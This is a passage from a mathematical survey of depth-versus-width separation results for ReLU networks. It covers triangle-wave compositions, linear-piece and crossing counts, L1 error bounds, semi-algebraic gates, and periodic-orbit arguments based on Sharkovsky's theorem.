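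If a network with m nodes computes g, then a network with only 30 more nodes computes 1,024 copies of g.

When a signal lacks this symmetry, every second copy is a mirror image. For example, g(z) = z gives the triangle wave Δ^k itself rather than a row of ramps that each climb to 1 and then jump back to 0.

Gantumur and Bolorkhuu (2026), in *Exact ReLU realization of binary affine refinement iterates via reflection folding*, found a way to undo the mirroring for some signals. The simplest case is a piecewise linear signal h that is 0 at both ends and changes sign under reflection, so that h(1 − z) = −h(z). After one fold, the right-hand copy has the wrong sign. Let a = h(Δ(x)) and s = x − 1/2. Since a is 0 at the fold and h has a bounded slope, |a| is at most K|s| for some constant K. The expression

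−a + r(a − Ks) − r(−a − Ks)

then equals a on the left half and −a on the right half, which restores the sign. Gantumur and Bolorkhuu combine this switch with a memory of earlier folds to compute a larger family of functions, built up by repeated rescaling and adding. Their networks have a fixed width and a depth proportional to the number of steps.

### One block, used many times

Every copy of Δ has the same weights, so a recurrent network can store one copy and apply it k times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Telgarsky uses this version in the 2015 note, and it has three distinct nodes however large k is. Each weight and constant in Δ is 0, 1, 2, −4 or −1/2.

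The note also describes how each pass simplifies a classification task with 2^k evenly spaced points, starting at 0 and stopping one step short of 1, with alternating labels 0 and 1. The points x and 1 − x have the same label, and Δ sends them to the same place, so each pass leaves a task of the same kind with about half as many distinct points. With eight points, the first pass moves them all to 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and the second to 0, 1/2 or 1. After the third pass, every point is at 0 or 1 and its position equals its label, as the last row of the table shows. Adding a few nodes to a deep network can correct a fixed fraction of all the points, whereas adding them to a network with one hidden layer can correct only a few.

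Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, describes folding as recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a folded input. A single if-statement in such a procedure can create exponentially many affine pieces. The network's depth limits how many times the procedure can call itself. A ReLU network can carry out an if-statement only when the two branches agree where they meet. The branches 2x and 2 − 2x of Δ meet this condition because both equal 1 at x = 1/2.

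A recurrent network has no such limit. For every Turing machine, Bournez and colleagues construct a ReLU block of width 4 that simulates the machine when iterated, with the number of iterations proportional to the machine's running time. So no algorithm can decide in general whether iterating such a block will ever take some point of one given region into another.

### Why equal spacing matters

An L1 lower bound depends on both the number of oscillations and how much of the domain they cover. Suppose we squeeze the 512 triangles of Δ^10 into the interval [0, 0.001] and set the function to 0 everywhere else. The squeezed wave crosses the level 1/2 as often as Δ^10, but the zero function approximates it with an L1 error of 0.0005.

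By contrast, the crossings of Δ^k are evenly spaced. Δ^k crosses 1/2 at the midpoint of each affine piece, so neighbouring crossings are 2^(−k) apart. Between each neighbouring pair, the graph and the level 1/2 enclose a triangle with base 2^(−k) and height 1/2, whose area is 2^(−k)/4. The intervals at the two ends of [0,1] are half as wide, so the triangles there have half the area.

Suppose another function stays on the wrong side of 1/2 throughout one of the full-width intervals. The gap between the two functions is at least the distance from Δ^k to 1/2, so the interval adds at least 2^(−k)/4 to the L1 error. There are about 2^k intervals, so a function on the wrong side throughout a quarter of them has an L1 error of at least about 1/16, however large k is and wherever those intervals lie. Telgarsky warns in his notes that the similar map 4x(1 − x) lacks this even spacing.

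The 2015 note did not need this calculation, because each point in its classification task counts equally, however close together the points are.

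## Why shallow networks cannot follow the oscillations

To stay close to Δ^k, a function has to cross the level 1/2 about 2^k times. A straight line crosses a level at most once, so a ReLU network with few affine pieces cannot cross it that often. The lower bounds in Telgarsky's 2015 note and in the lecture notes both rely on counting how many pieces a network of given depth and size can have.

### Adding and composing bent lines

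If f and g are continuous functions on the line with s and t affine pieces, their sum can bend only where f or g bends. Since f has s − 1 bends and g has t − 1, the sum has at most s + t − 2 bends and therefore at most s + t − 1 pieces. Telgarsky rounds the bound on pieces up to s + t. Multiplying a function by a constant or adding a constant to it creates no new bends, so a weighted sum has at most as many pieces as its terms have in total.

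The composition f(g(x)) can have many more pieces. Along a single piece of g, g(x) only increases, only decreases, or stays constant, so it passes each bend of f at most once. Each piece of g therefore gives at most s pieces of f(g(x)), for a total of at most st.

The sum of ten functions with ten pieces each has at most 91 pieces, while their composition can have as many as ten billion. Telgarsky compares this with polynomials, where adding two of degree 10 gives degree at most 10, but composing them gives degree 100. A polynomial's degree limits how many times it can cross a given horizontal line.

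A composition f ∘ g reaches the limit of st pieces only if the range of every piece of g contains every breakpoint of f. Most functions fall well short of this, and Telgarsky cites the difficulty as part of the motivation for Δ. Each of the two pieces of Δ covers all of [0,1], so each further application doubles the number of pieces.

### How many pieces a network can have

Suppose a ReLU network with one input has L layers of m nodes each. Each node in the first layer applies max(0, z), which has two linear pieces, to an affine function of the input, so its output has at most 2 linear pieces.

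Suppose every node in some layer has at most N pieces as a function of the input x. A node in the next layer takes a weighted sum of m such functions, which has at most mN pieces, and its ReLU at most doubles that to 2mN. Each layer after the first therefore multiplies the bound by 2m, so a node in layer L has at most 2(2m)^(L−1) pieces. A weighted sum of the m nodes in layer L has at most m times as many, which is (2m)^L. This bound holds whether the network ends in a ReLU node, as Telgarsky's do, or in a weighted sum with no ReLU.

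If the layers have different widths m₁, …, m_L, the same induction bounds the number of pieces by 2^L · m₁ · … · m_L. For a fixed total of m nodes, this product is largest when every layer has m/L nodes, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. A network with m nodes in L layers therefore has at most (2m/L)^L pieces.

The number of nodes is in the base of this expression and the number of layers is in the exponent. With 60 nodes in three layers of 20, the bound is 40³ = 64,000 pieces. With the same 60 nodes in ten layers of six, it is 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion.

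The induction overcounts because nodes in a layer inherit the same bends from the layer below, and it counts those shared bends separately for each node. A better count starts with an interval of the input on which every output of one layer is straight. Each of the n nodes in the next layer bends at most once there, because its input is straight, so together they split the interval into at most n + 1 parts. Each layer of n nodes therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most n + 1, and L layers of m nodes give at most (m + 1)^L pieces.

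*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the maximum number of linear regions for a network with one input as the product of n + 1 over the layers, where n is the number of nodes in each layer. It proves that some network reaches this maximum if every layer has at least three nodes, so the bound cannot be improved in general. For three layers of 20 nodes, the maximum is 9,261, while the simpler induction gives 64,000. Telgarsky's count is too high by a factor of less than 2 per layer, which makes little difference to his theorems.

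### Points with alternating labels

The 2015 note uses the piece count to bound the error on its task with alternating labels. The n = 2^k points lie at i/2^k for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1, with label 0 for even i and 1 for odd i. A network labels x as 1 if its output is at least 1/2, and as 0 otherwise. Its error is the fraction of points it mislabels.

(The note prints the spacing between points as 2^(−n), but the proof needs 2^(−k). For k = 3, the printed spacing would put all eight points between 0 and 0.03, where Δ³ stays below 1/4 and would label every one of them 0.)

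By Telgarsky's theorem, some ReLU network with 2k layers of at most two nodes each labels every point correctly, but every ReLU network with l layers of at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) nodes each gets at least 1/6 of the points wrong.

The deep network is Δ^k. By the formula for the wave, its value at i/2^k is 0 for even i and 1 for odd i, so it equals the label at each of these points.

Let g be a network with p affine pieces. Telgarsky counts at most one crossing of the level 1/2 inside each piece and one at each boundary between pieces, so g has at most 2p − 1 crossings. These divide the line into at most 2p intervals, and g assigns the same label to every point within an interval.

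Intervals with one or two points contain at most 4p points between them, so at least n − 4p points lie in intervals with three or more. In such an interval the correct labels alternate while the network's label stays the same, so at least a third of the points are wrong. The worst case is an interval of three points in which only the middle one is wrong. The error of g is therefore at least

(n − 4p)/(3n) = 1/3 − 4p/(3n).

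A network with l layers of m nodes has p ≤ (2m)^l affine pieces. If m is at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1), then (2m)^l is at most 2^(k−3) = n/8. Substituting p = n/8 into the lower bound on the classification error gives 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

When k = 20 and l = 2, there are 1,048,576 points, and each layer of the shallow network can have at most 2^7.5 nodes, or 181 after rounding down. Two layers of 181 nodes give at most 362² = 131,044 pieces and so at most 262,088 intervals. At least 524,400 points share an interval with two or more others, and the shallow network mislabels at least 174,800 of them, just over a sixth of all the points. The deep network labels every point correctly with 40 layers of at most two nodes each, or 60 nodes in total.

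The bound of 1/6 can be improved. An interval with r points contains at least (r − 1)/2 errors. Summing over at most 2p intervals gives at least (n − 2p)/2 errors, or a fraction of at least 1/2 − p/n of the points. With p at most n/8, the error is at least 3/8, which in the example is more than 393,000 wrong labels. A network that outputs 0 everywhere gets half the points wrong, so the shallow networks in the theorem can do only slightly better. Telgarsky's 2016 proof uses this second count.

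The limit on the width falls quickly as the number of layers grows. The table gives the largest number of nodes per layer for which the 2015 theorem guarantees an error of at least 1/6.

| Layers | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 181 | about 199 trillion |
| 5 | 5 | about 346,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 415 |
| 20 | none | 14 |

For k = 20, the theorem rules out almost no networks with more than a few layers. For k = 100, it rules out a network with ten layers of 415 nodes each, or 4,150 nodes in total, while the deep network has 300 nodes in 200 layers.

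If l = √(k − 3), the width limit becomes 2^(l − 1), which is exponential in the shallow network's number of layers, l. The deep network then has roughly 2l² layers. The theorem in the lecture notes has the same scaling.

### From wrong labels to L1 error

The theorem in the lecture notes is that, for every L of at least 2, the wave Δ^(L²+2) has L1 distance at least 1/32 from every ReLU network with at most L layers and at most 2^L nodes. Counting the points a network labels wrongly is not enough to prove this, because the network could label many points wrongly and still be close to the target on average, if its output were just on the wrong side of 1/2 at those points and accurate elsewhere.

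As L² + 2 copies of Δ, the wave takes 3L² + 6 nodes in 2L² + 4 layers. The exponent L² + 2 comes from the piece count. A network with L layers and 2^L nodes has at most

(2 · 2^L/L)^L ≤ (2^L)^L = 2^(L²)

pieces, because 2/L is at most 1. Networks with fewer layers also stay within this limit. Write P for 2^(L²). The wave has 2^(L²+2) = 4P pieces, four times as many as any of the shallow networks.

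As before, the wave and the level 1/2 enclose a triangle between each pair of neighbouring crossings. There are 4P − 1 of these triangles, not counting the two half-width ones at the ends of [0,1]. They alternate above and below the level, and each has area 1/(16P).

Let g be one of the shallow networks. On each of its affine pieces, g passes through the level 1/2 at most once. Since g is continuous, it cannot jump across the level between pieces, so it changes sides at most P times. (If it changes sides exactly at a corner, count the change with the piece to the left.)

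Discard every triangle within whose base g changes sides. That removes at most P triangles and leaves at least 3P − 1. The changes of side separate the remaining triangles into at most P + 1 runs, and g stays on one side of the level throughout each run. Because the triangles alternate, a run of r triangles has at least (r − 1)/2 on the opposite side from g. Over all the runs, the number of triangles on the opposite side is at least

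((3P − 1) − (P + 1))/2 = P − 1.

Each of these triangles lies between the graphs of g and the wave, so its whole area counts towards the L1 error. The error is therefore at least (P − 1)/(16P). This bound is smallest at L = 2, where P = 16 and the bound is 15/256, or about 0.059. It rises towards 1/16 as L grows, so the error always exceeds 1/32.

For L = 2, the target is Δ^6, which has 64 linear pieces and forms 63 full triangles with the line y = 1/2. A network with two layers and four nodes has at most 16 pieces, so it crosses this line at most 16 times. That leaves at least 47 triangles where the network doesn't cross the line, in at most 17 runs of consecutive triangles. At least 15 of these triangles, each with area 1/256, are on the opposite side of the line from the network.

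Telgarsky (2023), in *Deep learning theory*, a draft rewrite of the lecture notes, calls this step "counting triangles". The draft discards two triangles for each piece of g and counts half of the rest as missed. This count is slightly too high, because a run of three triangles guarantees only one on the opposite side. The 2016 paper uses (r − 1)/2 to allow for runs of odd length, and the continuity of g makes up for the resulting loss in the count.

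One missed triangle would be enough to bound the uniform error from below. At its tip, the wave equals 0 or 1 while g is on the other side of 1/2, so they differ by at least 1/2.

### A bound for one hidden layer

The triangle count does not depend on the exponent L² + 2. For any wave Δ^k and any continuous function with p affine pieces, the same steps give an L1 error of at least

1/8 − (p + 1)/2^(k+2).

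The bound never exceeds 1/8 because it ignores any error on the triangles that lie on the same side as g. A constant output of 1/2 actually has error 1/4.

A single hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs computes Δ^10 exactly. By the formula above, an error below 1/16 requires p + 1 > 256. A single hidden layer of m nodes has at most m + 1 pieces, so m must be at least 255. Allowing a moderate error therefore shrinks the shallow network by a factor of about four at most. For Δ^30, the same error bound requires more than 268 million nodes in a single hidden layer, while composing 30 copies of Δ takes 90.

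### How large the gap is

For small L, the theorem in the lecture notes rules out only shallow networks that are smaller than the deep network. At L = 2, it rules out shallow networks with up to four nodes, while the deep network has 18. The shallow networks' size limit, 2^L, first exceeds the deep network's 3L² + 6 nodes at L = 8.

At L = 10, the deep network has 306 nodes, while a network with at most ten layers needs more than 1,024 to get below an error of 1/32, a factor of just over three. At L = 20, the deep network has 1,206 nodes, while a network with at most 20 layers needs more than 1,048,576, a factor of about 870.

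A tighter bound on the number of pieces raises the number of nodes a shallow network needs. A network with m nodes in L layers has at most (m/L + 1)^L pieces, which is no more than 2^(L²) if m is at most L(2^L − 1). The rest of the proof is unchanged, so at L = 10 a shallow network needs more than 10,230 nodes rather than 1,024.

Little further increase is possible, because a slightly larger shallow network computes the wave exactly. One hidden layer of 2^a nodes computes Δ^a, with one node for each piece. Suppose a network stacks L such layers, with a = L + 1 for two of them and a = L for the rest. The exponents add up to L² + 2, so the network computes Δ^(L²+2) with (L + 2) · 2^L nodes.

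| L | Layers in the deep network | Nodes in the deep network | Nodes excluded by the theorem, up to | Nodes excluded by the better count, up to | Nodes that suffice in L hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 54 | 81 | 32 | 155 | 224 |
| 8 | 132 | 198 | 256 | 2,040 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 204 | 306 | 1,024 | 10,230 | 12,288 |
| 20 | 804 | 1,206 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,500 | 23,068,672 |

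For L = 2, the shallow network is smaller than the deep one. It computes Δ^6 with 16 nodes, in two hidden layers of eight, while the deep network uses 18 nodes for its six copies of Δ. By L = 10, a network with ten hidden layers needs more than 30 times as many nodes as the deep one.

### One wave at several depths

The same stacking shows how many nodes each extra layer saves when the target stays fixed. Take the wave Δ^20, which has 1,048,576 pieces. For each number of hidden layers, the table gives a number of nodes sufficient to compute Δ^20 exactly, and a lower bound, from the piece and triangle counts, on the number needed for an L1 error below 1/16.

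| Hidden layers | Nodes that suffice | Nodes required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 262,143 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 1,022 |
| 4 | 128 | 87 |
| 5 | 80 | 56 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 |

Most of the saving comes from adding a second hidden layer, which reduces about a million nodes to two layers of 1,024. Going from five layers to ten only halves the total, from 80 nodes to 40. Twenty layers of two nodes also total 40, so the last ten layers save nothing.

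If k is a multiple of l, then l layers of 2^(k/l) nodes compute Δ^k. A network with k hidden layers of two nodes computes the same wave, so the shallow network's width depends on the ratio of the two depths, k/l. If the deep network is twice as deep, the shallow one needs four nodes per layer, and the two networks have the same total size. If the deep network is ten times as deep, the shallow one needs about a thousand.

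If the ratio of k to L is fixed, the required width increases by only a fixed factor. An exponential gap requires the ratio to grow. In Telgarsky's theorem it grows in proportion to L, so the deep network has on the order of L² layers. Smaller powers of L also work but give a weaker result. For example, a network with L layers needs a width of roughly 2^√L to follow a wave with k close to L^1.5.

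### Why the theorem does not separate L from L + 1

The theorem compares networks of depth L with a network of depth 2L² + 4, and it leaves open whether one extra layer can make an exponential difference. It cannot for these waves, because adding a layer to a network with l hidden layers only reduces the required width from about 2^(k/l) to about 2^(k/(l+1)). The larger width is the smaller one raised to the power (l + 1)/l. This power is 2 when going from one hidden layer to two, which would reduce a width of 1,048,576 to 1,024, but only 1.1 when going from ten to eleven.

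Other target functions of a single input don't produce an exponential gap in size between two fixed depths on [0,1] either. A network with l hidden layers of m nodes each has at most (m + 1)^l pieces, and a network with one hidden layer can compute the same function on [0,1] using one node per piece. For example, one layer of at most 1,030,301 nodes can replace three layers of 100 nodes. For fixed l, this bound grows only as a power of m.

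The argument fails with several inputs, because one hidden layer can no longer place a separate bend wherever one is needed. Telgarsky suggested in 2016 that k and k + 1 layers should still be separated when the number of inputs is large. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves an exponential separation between k and k + 1 layers for every k ≥ 2, counting the output layer.

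## Extending the argument to other gates and other maps

Some networks contain nodes that multiply their inputs or pick out the largest one, and the graphs of these networks can curve or jump. Counting straight pieces is no longer useful, but the input line can still be divided into intervals on which the output stays on one side of 1/2. In his 2016 paper, Telgarsky bounds the number of these intervals for a broad class of nodes.

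### Semi-algebraic gates

A gate is the function that a node computes from its incoming values v = (v₁, v₂, …). The paper's semi-algebraic gates are polynomials that switch on and off. Each gate has a list of test polynomials q₁, …, q_t, and its output depends on which of them are negative:

f(v) = Σⱼ pⱼ(v) · ∏(i in Lⱼ) 1[qᵢ(v) < 0] · ∏(i in Uⱼ) 1[qᵢ(v) ≥ 0].

The polynomial pⱼ contributes to the sum only when every test in Lⱼ is negative and every test in Uⱼ is nonnegative. Otherwise, at least one of its indicators is 0. A gate is (t, α, β)-semi-algebraic if it has t tests of degree at most α and polynomials pⱼ of degree at most β.

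| Gate | Formula | t | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (a·v + b) · 1[a·v + b ≥ 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum of two values | v₁ · 1[v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0] + v₂ · 1[v₁ − v₂ < 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of two values | v₁v₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision tree with n nodes | constants switched by threshold tests | n | 1 | 0 |

A product needs no tests, but the table lists one because the theorem below divides by t, the number of tests. For the maximum of r values, Telgarsky counts r(r − 1) tests, though one per pair is enough. A decision tree compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, goes left or right depending on the result, and repeats until it reaches a constant. Boosted decision trees, which practitioners often use, are weighted sums of many such trees.

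The definition therefore covers convolutional networks with ReLU and maximum gates, the sum-product networks that Delalleau and Bengio studied, and boosted trees. It leaves out the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is not a polynomial on any interval.

### The 2016 theorem

For every k ≥ 1 and any number of inputs, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes computes a function at L1 distance at least 1/64 from every network of (t, α, β)-semi-algebraic gates with at most k layers and at most 2^k/(tαβ) nodes. The function is also at least this far from every weighted sum of t decision trees with at most 2^(k³)/t nodes each.

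The target is Δ^(k³+4), applied to the first input. For k = 3, this is Δ^31, which has 93 nodes in 62 layers. Boosted trees with up to 2^27 nodes in total (about 134 million) cannot approximate it, but the theorem excludes shallow ReLU networks only up to eight nodes. This limit first exceeds the size of the target at k = 13, where the limit is 8,192 nodes and the target has 6,603.

### Counting crossings instead of pieces

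The proof tracks the number of polynomial pieces and their degree from layer to layer. Suppose that each node in one layer, as a function of a single input x, has at most N pieces, each a polynomial of degree at most D, and that a gate in the next layer has w incoming values.

The breakpoints of all the incoming functions divide the line into at most wN intervals. On each interval, each of the gate's tests becomes a polynomial in x of degree at most αD, so it has at most αD roots and splits the interval into at most 1 + αD parts. With t tests, the gate's output has at most twN(1 + αD) pieces. On each piece, the gate applies one polynomial of degree at most β to polynomials of degree at most D, so its output has degree at most βD.

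The degree is therefore at most β^i after i layers. A higher degree also means more pieces in the next layer, because polynomials of higher degree can have more roots. Layer i multiplies the number of pieces by up to 2twαβ^(i−1), and over l layers the powers of β multiply to β^(0+1+…+(l−1)), whose exponent grows like l². Telgarsky rounds this up. For a network with m gates in l layers, his bound on the crossing number is

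2(2tαm/l)^l · β^(l²).

For ReLUs β is 1, so the last factor disappears and the rest is twice the earlier bound on pieces. About k² copies of Δ are therefore enough against ReLU networks.

The theorem for general gates needs k³ copies because it limits only the product tαβm. A network with few nodes can use gates of degree close to 2^k, so β^(k²) can be close to 2^(k³). If we fix the degree in advance, k² is again the right order. For example, with t = α = 1, β = 2 and up to 2^k gates in k ≥ 2 layers, the crossing number is at most 2^(2k²+1), and the wave Δ^(2k²+3) has at least four times as many intervals.

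For decision trees, only the total number of nodes matters. Along a line, each threshold test changes its result at most once, so the crossing number of t boosted trees with n nodes each is at most 2tn. So to approximate the wave, boosted trees need a total number of nodes comparable to the wave's number of crossings.

The rest of the proof compares the intervals of the wave f with those of the shallow function g. The argument about runs of alternating triangles shows that g is on the wrong side throughout at least a fraction

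1/2 − Cr(g)/Cr(f)

of the intervals of f, where Cr is the crossing number. It doesn't matter whether g is continuous, because a jump across the level counts as a crossing. In the theorem, Cr(g) is at most a quarter of Cr(f), so g is on the wrong side in at least a quarter of the intervals. Telgarsky bounds the area of every interval from below by a value smaller than the half-width triangles at the ends, and that gives 1/64. With the true areas of the full-width triangles, the same count gives a bound close to 1/16.

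### Several inputs

With d inputs, the target is f(x) = Δ^(k³+4)(x₁), which depends only on the first input. If we fix the other inputs at some values y and vary only x₁, the point x moves along a line through the cube. A shallow network g restricted to this line is a network with one input. Its first-layer gates have the same t, α and β as before, because substituting numbers for some variables does not raise the degree of a polynomial.

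The one-dimensional argument therefore gives an average error of at least 1/64 along this line for every choice of y, and averaging over y gives the same bound for the whole cube. Telgarsky calls this step an extremely primitive version of the random projections used for Boolean circuits. This step extends the theorem to any number of inputs, but additional inputs do not make the target harder to approximate.

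### Most labelings are hard for deep networks too

The deep network in the theorem can assign alternating labels to about 2^(k³) points. Another theorem in the same paper implies that a network of this size can produce very few of the possible labelings of those points.

Fix the layout of a network with l layers, m semi-algebraic gates and p adjustable parameters, choose n points, and label each one 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. If

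n ≥ 8pl² ln(8emtαβp(l + 1)) + 4 ln(1/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the parameters mislabels at least a quarter of the points.

The proof uses a bound on the number of labelings of the n points that the network can produce as its parameters vary, which is at most (8enmtαβ^l)^(p(l+1)). For a fixed architecture, this bound grows only as a power of n, while the number of possible labelings is 2^n. The probability that random labels agree with one particular labeling on more than three quarters of the points is at most e^(−n/8). For large n, that probability multiplied by the number of labelings the network can produce is tiny.

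The network for Δ^31 has 217 adjustable weights and constants. With the weights that compute Δ^31, it correctly labels more than two billion evenly spaced points whose labels alternate. If the labels are random, about 115 million points are enough that, with probability 99%, every choice of weights mislabels at least a quarter of them. In general, about k⁹ randomly labeled points are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Telgarsky concludes that the functions his theorem exhibits are quite few.

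### Zigzags with movable corners

Even if hard functions are few, they need not be isolated. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) constructed hard functions that vary continuously with a set of parameters. They start with a zigzag on [0, M] that has w straight pieces, each rising from 0 to M or falling from M to 0. The w − 1 corners between the pieces can be anywhere, as long as they stay in order. A hidden layer of w ReLUs computes the zigzag.

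Composing k such zigzags, each with its own corners, gives a function with w^k pieces. We can move any of the k(w − 1) corners without changing the number of pieces. The piece count implies that a network with k′ ≤ k hidden layers must have at least ½k′w^(k/k′) − 1 nodes to compute the function exactly.

The width w makes the gap larger than exponential. For instance, a network with 100 hidden layers of ten nodes each (1,000 in total) can compute a function that needs about 50 billion nodes in a network with ten hidden layers. If each of the 100 layers has two nodes, as in the triangle wave, the same formula gives only 5,119 nodes for the ten-layer network.

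Arora and colleagues also note that, for ReLU networks, their method improves the size bound in the 2016 theorem. When the target has about k³ layers and the shallow network has k, the shallow network needs on the order of 2^(k²) nodes rather than 2^k. Telgarsky's result gives a weaker bound in this case but covers many more kinds of gate.

The lower bound for exact computation holds wherever the corners are placed. But the L1 theorem covers only evenly spaced corners, so it does not settle how the L1 error behaves when the spacing is uneven.

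### Periodic orbits

Telgarsky ended the 2016 paper by asking for a characterization of the functions that shallower networks cannot approximate well. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues, 2019) gave a partial answer for functions formed by iterating a continuous map f from an interval to itself.

A small change in weights can determine whether iteration produces oscillations. If we halve the height of the triangle map, its slopes become 1 and −1 and its values lie between 0 and 1/2. The new map leaves every number in that range unchanged, so applying it a hundred times gives the same graph as applying it once.

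The relevant difference is in the maps' periodic points. A point has period n if it first returns to itself after n applications of f. Under the triangle map, 2/9 goes to 4/9, then to 8/9 and back to 2/9, so it has period 3. The only periodic points of the halved map are fixed points, which have period 1. The map 1 − x has one fixed point, 1/2, and every other point in [0,1] has period 2.

In 1964 Oleksandr Sharkovsky proved that some periods force others to exist. He arranged the positive whole numbers in the order

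3, 5, 7, …, 2·3, 2·5, 2·7, …, 4·3, 4·5, 4·7, …, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

If a continuous map of an interval to itself has a point of some period, it also has points of every period later in the list. A map with a point of period 3 therefore has points of every period. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke rediscovered this special case in 1975, in the paper that introduced the mathematical term "chaos".

Period 3 also forces the number of crossings to grow exponentially. Let A be the interval from 2/9 to 4/9 and B the interval from 4/9 to 8/9. The triangle map sends the endpoints of A to 4/9 and 8/9, so by continuity the image of A covers B. The map sends the endpoints of B to 8/9 and 2/9, so the image of B covers both A and B.

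Now let aₜ and bₜ be the number of times the graph of f^t sweeps across A and across B. One more application of f turns each sweep across A into a sweep across B, and each sweep across B into one across both. Hence

aₜ₊₁ ≥ bₜ and bₜ₊₁ ≥ aₜ + bₜ.

For t = 0, the function is x, which sweeps across each interval once. The lower bounds on bₜ are therefore the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. They grow by a factor that approaches the golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the positive solution of λ² = λ + 1. The argument uses the values of the map at only three points and works, up to a mirror image, for any continuous map with a point of period 3. For Δ^10 it guarantees at least 144 sweeps, while the true number is 1,024.

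The general theorem covers every period that is not a power of 2. If the period is mp, where m is a power of 2 and p is an odd number greater than 1, then f^(mt) crosses some interval at least ρ^t times, where ρ > 1 depends on p. There is then a set of labeled points that f^(mt) classifies without error, but any ReLU network with l layers of at most ρ^(t/l)/8 nodes each misclassifies at least a quarter of them.

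In the 2019 theorem, ρ falls towards 1 as p grows. *Better Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks through the lens of Dynamical Systems* (Chatziafratis, Nagarajan and Panageas, 2020) uses more of the covering relations between the intervals and obtains a growth rate above √2 ≈ 1.414 for every odd period.

| Odd period | Growth rate, 2019 | Growth rate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
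| 5 | 1.380 | 1.513 |
| 7 | 1.285 | 1.466 |

The order in which an orbit visits its points can matter more than its period. The triangle map also has the orbit 2/17, 4/17, 8/17, 16/17, which rises three times before returning to the start. By Sharkovsky's theorem, period 4 by itself forces only periods 2 and 1. But the three intervals between these four points cover one another in a way that gives a growth rate of 1.839, more than any odd period guarantees. Longer orbits that keep rising until they return to the start give rates that approach 2, the true rate for Δ. Clayton Sanford and Vaggos Chatziafratis developed this approach in 2022.

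### When crossings give an L1 bound

Many tall swings guarantee a large uniform error but not a large L1 error, as with the squeezed triangle wave. Chatziafratis and colleagues found a condition on the Lipschitz constant K of f that guarantees a lower bound on the L1 error.

Suppose f^t swings between two heights x < y about ρ^t times. The slope of f^t is at most K^t, so each swing takes up a length of at least (y − x)/K^t. For every t, about ρ^t of these swings must fit into one interval, so K must be at least ρ.

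If K = ρ, the swings are as narrow as the slope allows and still fill a fixed share of the interval. The area between each swing and the level halfway between x and y is at least (y − x)²/(8K^t). The total over all swings is proportional to (ρ/K)^t, which is constant when K = ρ. Any ReLU network with l layers of u nodes then has L1 error at least (y − x)²/32 if (2u)^l ≤ ρ^t/8.

The triangle map meets the condition because its slope and growth rate are both 2. The map ρ|x| − 1 on [−1, 1] also meets it when ρ is one of the rates listed for 2020 in the table, and it then has a point of the corresponding period. With slope φ, for example, 43 compositions are enough to produce a function that no network with five layers of 20 nodes can approximate well. Chatziafratis and colleagues trained networks of this width on such functions and found errors close to the theoretical bound.

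When K is larger than ρ, the factor (ρ/K)^t shrinks to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing for large t. A small example shows that the L1 error really can disappear. Let r(z) = max(0, z) and

f(x) = 1/2 + 2r(x − 1/8) − 2r(x − 3/8) − 4r(x − 5/8) + 4r(x − 7/8).

On [0,1], this map equals 1/2 up to x = 1/8, rises to 1 at 3/8, stays there until 5/8, falls to 0 at 7/8 and stays at 0. The points 0, 1/2 and 1 form an orbit of period 3, so the number of crossings grows at least like φ^t. But the map sends all the points in each flat stretch to one of these three points, and they follow the orbit from then on.

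Only points on the two slopes avoid this, and half of them, by length, land on a flat stretch at the next step. After ten steps, less than 0.1% of [0,1] remains, in 144 short intervals. Everywhere else, f^t equals 0, 1/2 or 1 and is constant between neighbouring short intervals. A single hidden layer of 288 ReLUs can match those constants and join them with straight lines, so its L1 error is below 0.001 for every t ≥ 10. Any network with too few crossings still has a uniform error of at least 1/4.

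But the condition K = ρ is not necessary for an L1 bound. A lopsided triangle map f that peaks at x = 0.3 has a steepest slope of 1/0.3, about 3.3, while the number of pieces of f^k grows like 2^k. Every piece of f^(k−1) runs between 0 and 1 and has length at most 0.7^(k−1), and one more application of f turns it into a lopsided triangle. A straight line differs from such a triangle by more than 0.2 on average.

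A shallow network with P pieces is straight on all but at most P − 1 of the pieces of f^(k−1). If P is at most half of (1/0.7)^(k−1), these exceptions cover less than half of the domain, and the L1 error is at least 0.1. In this estimate, moving the corner lowers the shallow network's required growth rate from 2 to about 1.43, but the growth is still exponential.

### The logistic map

The best-known chaotic map of this kind is q(x) = 4x(1 − x), a case of the logistic map. Like the triangle map, it rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so q^k has the same number of crossings as Δ^k. Michael Schmitt used it in 2000 to study the size of networks with S-shaped activations, but the bounds then known for those networks were too loose to give an exponential gap.

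In the 2016 paper, Telgarsky proves a general theorem about single-peaked maps that covers q, but the error is averaged under a specially constructed distribution, which places half of the probability close to the points where q^k equals 0 or 1. For the ordinary L1 error, Telgarsky remarks in the lecture notes that using q in place of Δ in the proof would require replacing 1/32 with a quantity that decreases with L, because the crossings of q^k cluster together.

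The crossings do bunch up near 0 and 1. Write x = sin²θ, with θ between 0 and π/2. Then

q(x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

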